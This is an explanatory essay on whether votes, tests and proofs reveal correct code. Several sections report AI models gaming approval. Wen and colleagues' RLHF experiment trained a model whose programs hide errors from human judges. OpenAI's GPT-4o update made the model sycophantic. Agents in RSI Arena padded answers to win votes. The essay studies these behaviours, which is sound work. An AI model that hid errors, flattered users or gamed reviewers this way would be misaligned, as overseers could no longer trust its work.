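so an answer of 300 words against one of 100 gives 0.5. The calculation then expresses this in standard deviations, so that 1 means a typical difference. Headers, list items and bold text each have their own d and w. A computer estimates the weights and the scores together from the votes.

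*RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists the weights that Arena published in 2024. Length had a weight of 0.249, while headers, lists and bold text had weights between 0.019 and 0.031. If two equally good models wrote answers that differed in length by one standard deviation, the longer answer would win about 56% of the time. With the same difference in headers, lists or bold text, the more formatted answer would win at most 51% of the time.

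A style-controlled rating therefore estimates how often people would prefer a model if its answers looked like its rival's. The adjustment can correct too much, because it removes the average advantage of length whether the extra length comes from padding or from a step that a secure program needs. It can also correct too little, since a confident or cheerful tone may win votes as well. Arena later extended the method to emojis and sentiment, but acknowledged that answers with a positive tone may also be better answers, which observational data can't rule out.

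The ranking doesn't use an answer key, with or without style control. If a wrong answer and a right one have the same length and formatting, style control doesn't change how their votes count.

### Ten models in front of voters and benchmarks

Huang and colleagues compared votes with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions with a scoring rule. In autumn 2026 they gave ten AI agents, running on current models such as GPT-6 Astra and Grok 4.7, six days to turn the same unfinished Nvidia language model into a chat assistant. The agents chose the training data and wrote the code themselves. The researchers then tested the ten assistants on 20 benchmarks and in a blind voting arena, held online and at a research conference in San Francisco. They accepted 1,291 votes and used 795 of them for the ratings.

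Human ratings and overall benchmark progress had a rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Style control barely changed this (0.72). Individual benchmarks varied much more:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Who or what scores it | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildBench | Chat answers | An AI judge | 0.95 |
| Arena-Hard | Chat answers | An AI judge | 0.85 |
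| SciCode | Scientific programming | An automatic check | 0.82 |
| GPQA Diamond | Hard science questions | An answer key | 0.77 |
| AIME 2026 | Competition mathematics | An answer key | 0.10 |
| HMMT February 2026 | Competition mathematics | An answer key | −0.30 |

The two closest matches compare one kind of approval with another, because AI judges, like voters, decide by reading. AI judges also scored some of the benchmarks behind the overall figure of 0.73, so that figure overstates the evidence about correctness. SciCode and GPQA are better evidence that voters' favourites were also more often right, although a model would have done better with both voters and benchmarks just by finishing its answers properly.

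All of these figures are rough because they come from only ten models. A correlation of 0.73 is compatible with a true value from about 0.2 to 0.9. Huang and colleagues note that a correlation weaker than about 0.65 could be due to chance, so the two mathematics results don't show that voters disliked models that were good at mathematics.

Voters ranked the model with the best AIME score, 66.7%, eighth of ten. Nvidia's assistant scored 21.7% on the same test, with its step-by-step reasoning switched off, and was level with the top-rated agent's model. Voters had little chance to notice the eighth-placed model's strength in mathematics, because only about 12% of the questions the researchers could sort by topic were mathematical. That model's training also led it to reason at length before answering. In 8.6% of its answers, the reasoning used up the space the arena allowed, so the arena had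 to prompt it for a final answer.

The longer answer won 72% of the decisive votes. Its share rose from 57% when the two answers were nearly the same length to 81% when one was more than 6.7 times as long as the other. Some voters may well have chosen the longer answer because it was better, since the lowest-rated model gave a fifth of its answers in fewer than 150 characters and a full explanation can be more useful than a single line. Somebody would have to check the individual answers to tell how often this was the case and how often length alone swayed the vote.

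### Why approval becomes a worse measure once it is the target

Recording which answers people approve doesn't change the answers, but training does. Imagine a judge who approves 80% of correct answers, 10% of wrong answers with a visible error and 80% of wrong answers with a hidden one. A model that can't solve the harder problems learns to avoid visible errors, and its answers to those problems become wrong in ways that are harder to see:

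| | Chance of approval | Answers before training | Answers after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 80% | 50 | 50 |
| Wrong, with a visible error | 10% | 40 | 10 |
| Wrong, with a hidden error | 80% | 10 | 40 |
| Approved in total | | 52 | 73 |
| False approval rate | | 24% | 66% |
| Youden's J | | 0.56 | 0.14 |

Training has raised approval by 21 points without raising correctness. The chance that an approved answer is correct has fallen from 77% to 55%. The judge treats each kind of answer exactly as before, but the false approval rate has almost tripled because the mix of wrong answers has changed. A correction based on the judge's old error rates would therefore be out of date.

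When a model can fix an error as easily as hide it, training on approval should also raise correctness. The risk that the model learns to hide errors instead is greatest when problems are too hard for it and its errors are too subtle for the judge to notice, because a correct answer then gets no more approval than a plausible wrong one.

Arena calls it "a positive thing" when testing before release helps models optimise for millions of people's preferences. That is reasonable for tone or clarity, where people's preferences are much of what matters, but for correctness it depends on whether voters can see the errors.

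### Programs that pass the tests people write

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested this with real people. They distinguished three rewards:

- The true reward is whether an answer is correct. For programs, this meant passing every test in APPS, a collection of programming problems with 34 tests each on average.
- The human reward is whether a person with limited time judges the answer correct.
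- The training reward is a cheap automatic substitute for the human reward.

For programming, Wen and colleagues had too few human verdicts to train a reward model. In a pilot study, people judging programs wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests for each one. The researchers therefore rewarded the model for passing the two easiest APPS tests for each problem, meaning the two that its earlier programs had passed most often. Passing these tests correlated with human verdicts (0.59) almost as strongly as people's verdicts correlated with each other (0.63), and more strongly than true correctness did (0.49).

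The researchers used the reward to train Deepseek-Coder-7B, a small model with about seven billion parameters. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering, all experienced in Python, then judged programs the model wrote before and after training, without knowing which were which. The students had ten minutes for each program, could run it on their own test cases, and earned more for correct verdicts.

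A second task used questions about long passages, with another seven-billion-parameter model, Llama 2. The model chose one of two answers and argued for it, and 35 people had three minutes to decide which answer was right. Correctness barely rose on either task, but approval did:

| Task and training reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | False approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |
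| Reading, reward model trained on verdicts about similar arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |

In the programming results, practically all the extra approvals went to wrong programs. Correctness was unchanged, so each extra approval of a correct program would lower the students' error rate, and each extra approval of a wrong one would raise it. Approval rose by 14.3 points and the error rate by 14.4. Sensitivity stayed about the same, and J fell by nearly 0.2.

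The students were at least as careful with the trained model's programs, spending slightly longer on them (558 seconds against 540) and writing slightly more tests. Nine of the ten students made more errors after the model was trained, although with so few people the increase only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.049).

After training, the programs were harder to judge. Before training, a wrong program typically failed the first test a student wrote, but wrong programs from the trained model could pass all three to five of the student's tests. In one case, the trained model's program passed every test the student tried but only 26.8% of the APPS tests, compared with 58.3% for the earlier program. The trained model's code was also harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled loops and conditions, so students had to rely more on testing. It contained fewer of the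 mistakes they looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

Wen and colleagues also trained a model on the true reward, which was based on passing all the tests. Correctness improved, and false approvals increased much less than with the weak reward. The harm therefore seems to come from the weak reward and not from reinforcement learning in general.

But no human preferences went into the programming reward, so this part of the experiment shows the effect of training on weak tests that resemble people's own. As expected, training the model to pass easy tests made it better at passing them. More importantly, the improvement carried over to tests the students invented, which the model had never seen.

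### A re-examination of the experiment

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a 2026 machine-learning conference paper, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the experiment's code and found serious problems with the reading task. The software had cut the passages so short that, for 86 to 88% of the questions, the model couldn't have worked out the answer from what remained. The reward model didn't see the passage at all, so it couldn't reward accuracy. As a result, the model could learn little except how to argue persuasively.

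Chandna and colleagues repeated the training that used Chatbot Arena votes, but with full passages, the newer Llama 3.1 model and an instruction to reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they shortened the passages again and kept the other changes, the model learned very little, but its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose. Missing text was therefore a major cause of the original result, though the model or instructions also contributed.

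Wen told Chandna and colleagues that the reward model wasn't given the passages because human judges in earlier research hadn't seen the whole text either. They object that those judges had other information to help them decide. Their objection seems right to me as a criticism of the setup's realism, because a developer who wanted correct answers would try to give both models the text.

The programming result is better supported. The software cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens (the words and word fragments that language models process). The limit may have encouraged dense code that was harder to read. But the model trained on all the tests presumably worked under the same limits, and it led to a much smaller increase in false approvals, which suggests that the easy tests caused most of the harm. Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the programming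 experiment or any of the human judging, so the size of the effect remains uncertain. They accept the general claim that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead.

### Training on Stack Exchange upvotes

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) built a reward model from 100,000 pairs of technical answers on Stack Exchange, treating the answer with more upvotes in each pair as the preferred one. When they used it to train a language model, Llama-7B's average answer grew from 203 to 257 tokens.

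In the original data, the longer answer had more upvotes in 59.6% of pairs, so length only modestly predicted votes. The reward model relied on length more heavily, with a correlation of 0.55 between its scores and the length of different answers to the same question. To see how much of the improvement in score came from length, Singhal and colleagues compared answers of similar length from before and after training. About half the improvement remained, whereas only 2% remained for a reward model trained on human verdicts about general questions. Length may have mattered less on Stack Exchange because the answers were already close to the experiment's maximum length.

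Singhal and colleagues then discarded the votes and rewarded the model only for writing answers of about 250 tokens. AI judges chose this model's answers over the untrained model's in 59% of comparisons, compared with 58% for the model trained on upvotes. By that measure, training on 100,000 pairs of votes worked no better than rewarding a target length.

Results improved when the researchers removed pairs until longer and shorter answers won equally often. The new reward model was worse at predicting votes (61.9% correct instead of 70%), but the language model trained with it wrote answers of only 148 tokens, and the AI judges preferred these to the answers from ordinary upvote training 57% of the time. A reward model that predicts votes less accurately can therefore be better for training. The AI judges may themselves have been biased towards long answers, which makes their preference for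 the short ones more convincing.

None of these comparisons shows whether the answers worked. In the Java security sample, votes carried almost no information about security, so even a reward model that predicted votes perfectly would have done little to train a language model to write secure code.

### Thumbs-up and the GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, noticeably sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI completed the release on 25 April and began withdrawing the update three days later.

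OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models on several reward signals, including whether answers are correct and safe. The update that made its model more sycophantic added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In what it called an early assessment, OpenAI said it believes the update's changes together weakened the main signal, which had kept sycophancy in check, and that user feedback probably made this worse because people sometimes favour agreeable answers. It is uncertain how much the ratings contributed, because the update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and the account reports no test of the same update without the ratings.

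Approval also misled OpenAI when it decided to release the update. A small group of users tried the new model and seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy. It released the update because of the users' reactions, a decision it later described as "the wrong call". The trial was unlikely to reveal the problem, because people who give agreeable answers a thumbs-up will probably also like an agreeable model.

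OpenAI has since said it will block a release over problems such as deception or unreliability, even when user trials look good. The episode was mostly about personal conversations, but a programmer who asks whether their code is secure may also prefer to hear that it is.

### Retraining on votes in October 2026

The second stage of RSI Arena tested how current AI agents use human votes. Huang and colleagues gave each of the ten agents the 213 to 276 comparisons that included its model, and three more days to improve the model. Eight of the ten models improved their style-controlled rating relative to Nvidia's assistant, and the median gain across all ten was 28 points. A lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of votes, so 28 points is a small improvement.

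It is also uncertain. All ten gains depend on the rating of the same Nvidia assistant in two separate arenas. Each rating is based on only one or two hundred votes, so chance can easily move it by 30 points. An unlucky result for the Nvidia assistant in the second arena would have made every other model appear to improve. The agents also had extra training time, so even a real gain may not have come from the votes.

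Changes in human ratings and changes in benchmark progress had a correlation of −0.19. For ten models, that is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.7 to 0.5. It makes a strong positive relation unlikely, but it can't show that the two are unrelated. Individual models are more informative:

| Agent that trained the model | Gain on Nvidia's assistant (rating points) | Change in benchmark progress (points) | Median answer length |
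|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | +172 | +4 | 61 → 508 tokens |
| Step 5 Preview | +98 | +1 | 326 → 322 tokens |
| MiniMax M3.1 Flash | +68 | −18 | Longer |
| GPT-6 Astra | +6 | +11 | 519 → 305 tokens |

The agents used the votes to identify real faults in answers, including incompleteness and unnecessary refusals. They also discovered the preference for length without being told about it. One concluded that length was "the only lever" on votes and changed its model's instructions and training answers to produce longer replies. Another chose between versions of its model using a reward model that, by the agent's own measurement, predicted votes about as well as length alone did. But the Step model gained 98 points without writing longer answers, so agents could also win votes in other ways.

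With style control, the best agent's model again scored about level with Nvidia's assistant (1,061 against 1,054). In a short round of 65 direct comparisons, some with web search, people still chose Nvidia's assistant 39 times and the agent's model 18 times. Both results can be right, because people choose between the answers as they see them, including their style.

The MiniMax model had the largest conflict between votes and benchmarks. Much of its fall on the benchmarks came from answers that no longer ended in the format the scoring software required, so it may not have lost much knowledge. But it also became much more willing to help with harmful requests, and its score on a test of this rose from 2.6 to 24.5. Voters who asked ordinary questions would have had little chance to notice this change.

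## When is the check wrong and the crowd right?

Checks can also be wrong. A test suite can pass a faulty program or fail a sound one, and a security rule can go out of date. People who disagree with a check are therefore sometimes right, and sometimes they are judging a property that nobody checked. For example, when AI agents retrained their models on votes, much of the drop in the MiniMax model's benchmark scores came from the format of its answers, which voters had little reason to mind.

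### Tests that pass faulty programs

A test covers only the inputs its author chose. In 2023 the EvalPlus project gave HumanEval, a popular set of short Python problems, about 80 times as many tests, and models' scores fell by up to 29%.

SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source Python projects, has the same weakness. A model reads a bug report or a request and writes a patch, a set of changes to the project's code. To count as correct, the patch must pass hidden tests. The developers who originally solved the problem wrote those tests to confirm that their own fix worked, and they had no reason to anticipate every wrong one.

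*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) used an AI model to strengthen these tests. The model wrote tests for code that the patches affected but the existing tests never ran. It also wrote faulty patches that passed the existing tests, and then new tests to catch them. The stronger tests rejected 2,184 (19.8%) of the 11,041 patches that had passed the original ones. The leading agent's score dropped from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it from first place to fifth.

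In one task, a database tool had to give a password to another program in a form that allows only text. The original test used the password "secret", and 25 patches passed it but failed when the password was a number. The official fix converts the password to text first. But Yu and colleagues' summary of the request doesn't mention numeric passwords, so it is debatable whether the 25 patches were wrong. Because a stricter test can add a requirement that wasn't in the request, one in five is only a rough estimate of how many patches were faulty.

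Coding agents now write many tests, and these can be weaker still. *All Smoke, No Alarm* (Banik, 2026) classified 86,156 changes that five coding agents made to test files and found that 80.2% had only weak checks of the result or no explicit ones. A test with no explicit check fails if the program crashes but passes if it returns the wrong answer. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined agents' fixes for slow code. Only one fix in nine came with a performance test, and for most of the fixes that projects adopted, the new tests also passed on the old code.

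### Tests that fail sound programs

Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found that 59.4% of them had serious flaws in their tests or description.

One task was to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of data it expects. The tests load a function called "get_annotation", a name that isn't in the task description. A patch that solves the problem but gives the function another name fails before the tests check what it does. In another task, the tests cover three bugs, although the description covers only one of them.

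The 59.4% figure covers only problems that o3 had trouble with, which are more likely than the rest to have faulty tests. It amounts to 82 problems, so at least 16% of the benchmark is faulty. The research organisation Epoch AI had earlier estimated that 5% to 10% of the problems were flawed.

When a test requires something the description omits, passing it can even be a bad sign. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them required an option that the description didn't specify, and the model's written reasoning shows that it remembered the option from a later version of the software.

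OpenAI recommended switching to SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark with 731 public tasks, but later withdrew that advice. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of those tasks are broken. A review by AI agents and a researcher identified 200 broken tasks, and one by engineers identified 249. A separate audit, *SWE-bench Pro is even worse*, found that 15 to 24% were unsolvable, which is a narrower category because OpenAI also counted tasks whose tests let incomplete fixes pass.

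A judge that reads and runs the code can do better than a fixed script. In *SWE-Cycle*, Guan, Fu and colleagues (2026) collected 371 cases in which an AI judge of this kind disagreed with the usual scoring script, and asked people to settle them. The people sided with the AI judge in 98.6% of cases and with the script in 0.5%. The script had been too strict in 36% of cases and too lenient in 27%, and in another 33% the scoring itself had broken down. These figures don't show how often scripts are wrong overall, because the sample contains only disagreements and so omits any mistakes the script and the AI judge shared.

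### What maintainers notice

The maintainers of a software project decide which patches to merge into it. For *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR, which evaluates AI models, had four maintainers review 296 AI-written patches, 265 of which had passed SWE-bench's tests. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each patch. METR concludes that maintainers would refuse about half of the patches that pass.

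That estimate already allows for disagreement among maintainers. The four maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that their projects had merged, and accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's merge rate by 0.68, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted scored 50%. With only 47 patches, the true acceptance rate for human patches could be anywhere from roughly 55% to 80%, and METR did not include that uncertainty in its margins of error.

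Maintainers rejected some patches for poor style, and others because they didn't solve the problem or broke other code. In the second group, the maintainers, who could not run the tests, seem to have noticed faults that the tests missed. A rejection is an opinion until someone finds an input on which the patch fails, but testers can use it to decide where to look. The models had only one attempt and no feedback, and newer ones have since replaced them, so the rejection rate may be lower today.

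A project's decision to merge or refuse a patch doesn't prove whether the code is sound. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) followed 6,774 merged contributions from coding agents and found that the odds of a later fix were 1.62 times those for human contributions in the same projects. At the time of merging, the contributions that later needed a fix looked almost the same as the rest. *Why Are AI Agent Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?* (2026) studied 8,106 proposed fixes and found that some went unmerged because of timing or the project's workflow.

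### Security rules go out of date

The Java security study counted password-based encryption as insecure if the program repeated its scrambling calculation fewer than 1,000 times. An internet standards document had already recommended that minimum in 2000, and the US standards agency NIST gave the same one in 2010, adding that 10 million might suit especially critical keys. Since 2023, OWASP, a non-profit whose security advice many developers follow, has recommended 600,000 repetitions for storing passwords with a common version of the method.

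Fischer and colleagues could therefore label an answer with 1,000 repetitions "secure", although each guess would take an attacker only one six-hundredth of the computation needed at OWASP's figure. Raising the threshold can only turn secure labels into insecure ones, so the share of insecure answers would rise above the reported 45%. Only answers that turn a password into a key could be relabeled, so the finding that votes don't help would change only if those answers had unusually high or low scores.

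Programmers who approved such an answer in 2011 were following the guidance of the time. A researcher measuring how well they judged should use the rules in force when they voted. Someone deciding whether to copy the answer now needs the current rules, even though the voters were once right.

### False alarms

A static analyser works from the code alone, which often doesn't reveal what the code is for. For example, MD5 fingerprints are unsafe for storing passwords but adequate for finding accidental duplicates among photographs. Similarly, Java's ordinary random-number generator is dangerous in a login system but harmless in a dice game. An analyser that flags every use will raise false alarms, but flagging only the obvious cases will miss real flaws.

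Even an accurate analyser produces mostly false alarms when flaws are rare. Suppose that 20 snippets in 1,000 are faulty, and that the analyser flags 90% of the faulty ones and 5% of the sound ones. It flags 18 faulty snippets and 49 sound ones, so 73% of its warnings are wrong. A crowd that ignored all the warnings would be right about most of them but would miss the 18 real flaws.

Whether code is safe can also depend on where it runs. Suppose a short script accepts every certificate and connects to a test server on the same computer, using made-up data. No attacker sits between the two programs, and the data isn't worth stealing, so an asker is right to accept the code for that script. It would still count as insecure under the Java study's rules, which is a sensible warning to anyone who might paste it into a banking app. Both judgments are reasonable because the asker and the researchers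 had different uses in mind.

### What people want besides passing tests

A program can pass every test and still not meet part of the request. If someone asks for a function that calculates Fibonacci numbers with a loop, a recursive function can return the same numbers and pass. The user still has good reason to prefer an answer with a loop.

Zhong, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-IF*, measured how much this kind of instruction matters to voters. They wrote automatic checks for 30 instructions, such as a maximum line length or a particular style of documentation, and added them to two existing benchmarks. They then compared the results of up to 31 models with ratings based on more than 800,000 votes on coding questions in Arena, using a combined score:

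combined score = α × instruction following + (1 − α) × functional correctness

α sets the weight of instruction following in the combined score, from 0, where only the tests count, to 1, where only instruction following does. On everyday programming tasks, the combined score matched the ratings best at α = 0.4 and the order of the models best at α = 0.7. On both benchmarks, it predicted votes better than either measure alone. Of the two measures, instruction following better predicted the models' order on everyday tasks, while correctness better predicted it on competition problems.

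Part of the mixture's advantage is automatic, because Zhong and colleagues chose α to fit the same ratings they were predicting, and a mixture chosen that way can't do worse than its components. They report a clear margin, so the advantage is probably real, but its size is uncertain. The voters also wrote their own prompts and never saw the 30 instructions, so the study shows that models that follow instructions well tend to win votes, but not whether voters noticed any particular instruction.

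Satisfying extra instructions can make a program less likely to work. When Zhong and colleagues added five such instructions to each request, the models' scores on the functional tests fell by about 6% on average. A voter might reasonably accept or reject a slightly less reliable program that is easier to read, depending on what the program is for.

Some preferences are harder to turn into automatic checks, such as a preference for code that a colleague could maintain in a year's time. FrontierCode, a benchmark from the AI company Cognition, has maintainers write down what they would require before merging a solution. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* reports that they spent more than 40 hours on each task. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, a solution that fails any essential criterion scores zero. Writing the criteria down makes maintainers' standards explicit and repeatable,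 though the choice of criteria is still a matter of opinion.

### What a proof covers

Formal proof removes the problem of untested inputs. A function that takes two 32-bit numbers has about 18 billion billion possible inputs, and trying them all at a billion a second would take almost 600 years. A proof covers them all by logical argument, and a program called a proof checker confirms each step. Until recently, writing such proofs took too much work for most software. Experts needed 20 person-years to verify seL4, the core of an operating system.

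AI models are now greatly reducing the human work needed to produce proofs. Theorem Labs' *lf-lean* describes translating 1,276 statements from a logic textbook into another formal language and proving that the translations were faithful. The models completed 97% without human help. Theorem Labs estimates that the whole task would have taken one person almost three years.

A proof guarantees only the property it states, under the conditions it states. For example, a proof might show that test programs built from a library cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a fixed size, if they run a single thread, meaning one sequence of instructions at a time. The guarantee would not cover larger inputs, programs that run several threads, or other programs that use the library differently. It also would not show that the results are correct, since a program that always printed zero could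 be free of memory errors.

A proof can show that a program meets its specification, but the specification itself can be wrong. If the specification for a sorting program required only that the output be in order, a program that always returned an empty list would satisfy it. Theorem Labs derived its specification from the original textbook, so a faithful translation would preserve any mistake in the textbook. When proofs are easier to produce, developers can check many more properties, but somebody still has to choose them, and the people who use the software may know best which ones matter.

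### How to read a disagreement

When votes and a check disagree, the reader should find out which property people voted on, which property the check tested, and when each was done. If the properties differ, both verdicts can be right, and the reader should follow the one relevant to the intended use. If the properties are the same but the dates differ, the reader needs a new check against current rules and software.

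If the check and the crowd's votes concern the same property at the same date, one side is wrong. An input that makes the program fail is then better evidence than any number of votes, because anyone can run it. This holds only if the request really called for a different result, and the "get_annotation" test doesn't meet that condition. A pass is weaker evidence than a failure, since the tests may have missed the flaw. If an experienced maintainer objects to a patch that passed, the best response is to write a test for the objection.

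## What helps people judge answers they cannot check alone?

The aids that helped most gave people information they couldn't get by reading an answer, such as a security label or the result of running the code. Displays that explained an AI's work tended to make people faster and more confident, but no better at catching errors. Nobody has measured whether some well-known aids make people's verdicts more accurate.

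### Warnings beside the code

A reader looking at insecure code on Stack Overflow can usually find a secure version elsewhere on the site. Fischer, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Stack Overflow Considered Helpful!*, searched for alternatives to 6,442 insecure pieces of encryption code and found a secure one for the same purpose in 99.4% of cases. They trained a neural network to label such code and built the labels into a modified version of the site. Insecure code carried a warning that marked the faulty lines and linked to similar examples with no known flaw. If a reader copied it anyway, the rest of the page blurred and a reminder appeared.

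In an experiment, 16 students used the modified site and 11 used the ordinary one. They had an hour for five programming tasks, and nobody mentioned security beforehand. When the task was to create an encryption key, 85% of the solutions by students who used the modified site were secure, compared with 40% for the ordinary site. When it was to write a program that accepts only one server's certificate, the figures were 77% and 33%. The other three tasks showed no significant difference in security, and the modified site didn't affect how many solutions worked.

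The paper reports p-values below 0.001 for both improvements, which seems too low for so few people. The percentages correspond at most to 11 of 13 people against 4 of 10, and 10 of 13 against 3 of 9. An ordinary chi-squared test on those counts gives p-values of about 0.03 and 0.04. The evidence is still favourable, especially because a combined analysis of all five tasks also found a significant gain.

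The warnings alone didn't stop people from copying insecure code. Both groups copied about 27 insecure snippets for every 100 secure ones. But on three of the tasks, nobody using the modified site pasted insecure code into a solution. Fischer and colleagues credit the reminder, which appeared just as people were about to use the code. Participants received all the aids together, so the experiment can't confirm this.

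Some participants ignored the warnings. In the task of choosing a TLS version, all the insecure solutions came from code that the site had clearly marked as insecure. Another task required an initialisation vector, a value that prevents two encryptions of the same message from looking alike. Four of the insecure solutions there used code that the network had wrongly recommended. The others combined lines from correctly recommended examples in an insecure way, so even accurate labels on snippets don't guarantee a secure program.

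### Ranking secure pages first

Search engines can reduce the need for warnings by ranking insecure pages low, where few people will open them. Fischer, Stachelscheid and Grossklags (2021), in *The Effect of Google Search on Software Security*, recorded searches about encryption by 192 developers, who made 79% of their clicks on the top three results. The top three had a 23% chance of including an insecure Stack Overflow page and a 9% chance of including a secure one.

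The researchers then modified a Google search engine to move insecure pages down and secure ones up. Pages with a complete secure example got the largest boost, because a reader who finds only part of a solution has to search again and may end up on an insecure page.

In a second experiment, 218 developers wrote code for three encryption tasks, using either the modified search engine or the original. Re-ranking changed what they read. Of their clicks on Stack Overflow results with a security label, about a third went to insecure pages with the modified engine, compared with 84% with the original.

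The effect on their code is less certain. Across all participants, the odds that a solution was secure were about 9% higher with the modified engine, but the margin of error runs from 24% lower to 55% higher. The paper's claim of an improvement is based on the developers who searched most. They averaged 1.9 secure solutions out of three with the modified engine, compared with 1.6 for those who searched less. Both groups averaged about 1.6 with the original engine.

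The pattern is plausible, because a better ranking can only help people who use it. But participants chose how much to search, so the frequent searchers in the two groups may have differed in other ways. The group with the modified engine also had more people who submitted only one working solution (19 versus 9), and these people had searched unusually little.

Votes may still help rank pages once a check has identified the insecure ones. The researchers simulated a ranking that pushed the insecure pages down and sorted the secure ones by votes. This ranking scored 0.86 on a scale where 1 is the ideal order for security, compared with 0.45 for Google's ranking and 0.89 for the version in the experiment. They didn't test the vote-based version with developers.

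### Watching the program run

Voters who compare two long programs by reading them have to imagine what each would do. BigCodeArena, a voting site built on Chatbot Arena, runs both programs and lets voters use the results (Zhuo, Jin and colleagues, 2025, *BIGCODEARENA*). For example, someone who asks for a photo gallery can open both web pages and click through them. Voters can also edit the code and run it again. The site waits until both programs have finished before showing either, so that a faster model doesn't gain an advantage.

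The site collected more than 14,000 conversations in five months, and 4,731 of them supplied votes for its ranking. Seeing the programs run should help voters notice a broken button or an empty page. But Zhuo and colleagues didn't compare the same voters' choices with and without seeing the programs run, or check the choices against an answer key, so it isn't known how much more accurate the votes became.

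They did compare AI judges with and without the program's output, measuring how often each judge agreed with the human votes. GPT-4o agreed with 54.6% of votes when it saw only the code and 63.8% when it also saw the output, such as a screenshot. Most of the other judges improved too, but one fell from 57.3% to 46.8%. Claude Sonnet 4 gained 17 points on diagrams and six on problem-solving tasks. The voters had seen the programs run, so a judge that sees the output shares more of their information and should agree with them more often, even if the votes are wrong. Running a program also doesn't reveal hidden flaws such as the missing certificate check.

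### AI judges that run tests

In *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025) took 310 hard programming problems and paired a correct solution to each with a GPT-4 program that failed the tests. AI judges that only read the code picked the correct program in 26% to 42% of pairs, which is worse than guessing.

The likely reason is a difference in style. GPT-4 wrote all the wrong programs, while the correct ones came from an existing collection. The judges were also GPT models, and language models tend to prefer text that resembles their own. A judge that chose purely by style and picked the GPT-4 program in 74% of pairs would be right in the other 26%. If GPT-4 had written the correct programs instead, the same judge would have been right 74% of the time. The low scores therefore show that style can badly mislead a judge,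 but they don't measure how well these judges would compare two programs in the same style.

The researchers then gave the judges a tool that writes tests for each program, runs them and reports a conclusion. A judge based on GPT-4o rose from 38% to 72%, and one based on the much weaker GPT-3.5 rose from 31% to 71%. Since the two ended up close, most of the improvement probably came from the tool rather than the judge's ability to read code.

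Running code didn't always help judges. On easy programming problems, where the better judges were already right more than 97% of the time, accuracy fell by up to nine points, perhaps because of errors in the tool. Tools helped on one set of mathematics problems, but on a set of hard arithmetic problems, the best judge without tools was more accurate than every judge with them.

A more detailed prompt can sometimes help an AI judge nearly as much as web searches. In a test of long factual answers, searches raised the score of a GPT-4o judge with a simple prompt from 63% to 81%. With a more detailed prompt, which among other things asked it to write its own answer first, the judge reached 78% without searching. GPT-4o is now old, so newer judges may need less help.

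### Critiques from an AI

A critic model reads an answer and writes comments on its faults. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes an early example, OpenAI's CriticGPT. In one case, a program was supposed to open files only in a folder called "/safedir", and it checked whether the file's path began with that text. CriticGPT pointed out that a folder with a similar name would also pass the check. "/safedir-old", for instance, begins with the same characters.

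OpenAI trained CriticGPT by RLHF, using contractors' ratings of code critiques. The contractors first added subtle bugs to programs that ChatGPT had written, and described each bug as if they had found it in a review. They then rated several critiques of the altered program. Because they had added the bug themselves, they knew whether a critique had found it.

Longer critiques catch more bugs, but they also contain more trivial complaints and invented bugs. CriticGPT therefore generated several critiques of each program and chose the one with the highest value of

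reward model's score + λ × number of passages it comments on

where a larger λ favours longer critiques. There is no best setting for everyone, since some readers would rather dismiss false alarms than miss a bug.

The critic model CriticGPT caught substantially more planted bugs than contractors with a median of five years' Python experience, who spent about 50 minutes on each program. The comparison was probably harder on CriticGPT, because the contractors who planted the bugs were asked to choose bugs that a critic model missed at least once in three attempts. In ChatGPT training data that people had rated "flawless", the critics also found hundreds of errors that training would otherwise have rewarded.

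Contractors who started from CriticGPT's draft wrote more complete critiques than those working alone. They caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and included fewer invented ones. They deleted comments more often than they added them, so removing false alarms was much of their contribution.

McAleese and colleagues measured the quality of critiques, not whether the critiques helped people make better decisions about the code. Critiques probably help people reject more faulty programs, but the main tests used only programs with known bugs, so they can't show how many sound programs people would reject because of an invented bug. A reader who can't judge the code may not be able to judge the critique either.

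### Comments with a proof behind them

*VIVERRA* (Wu, Klopfenstein and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that shows readers only comments that a program has verified. An AI model writes a program in the language C together with assertions about it, such as that a list is in order at a certain point. A model checker then searches for any possible run of the program that would break each assertion. If it finds none, the assertion appears beside the code as a fact in plain English. In 17 programs, the checker verified 474 of 514 assertions without further assumptions.

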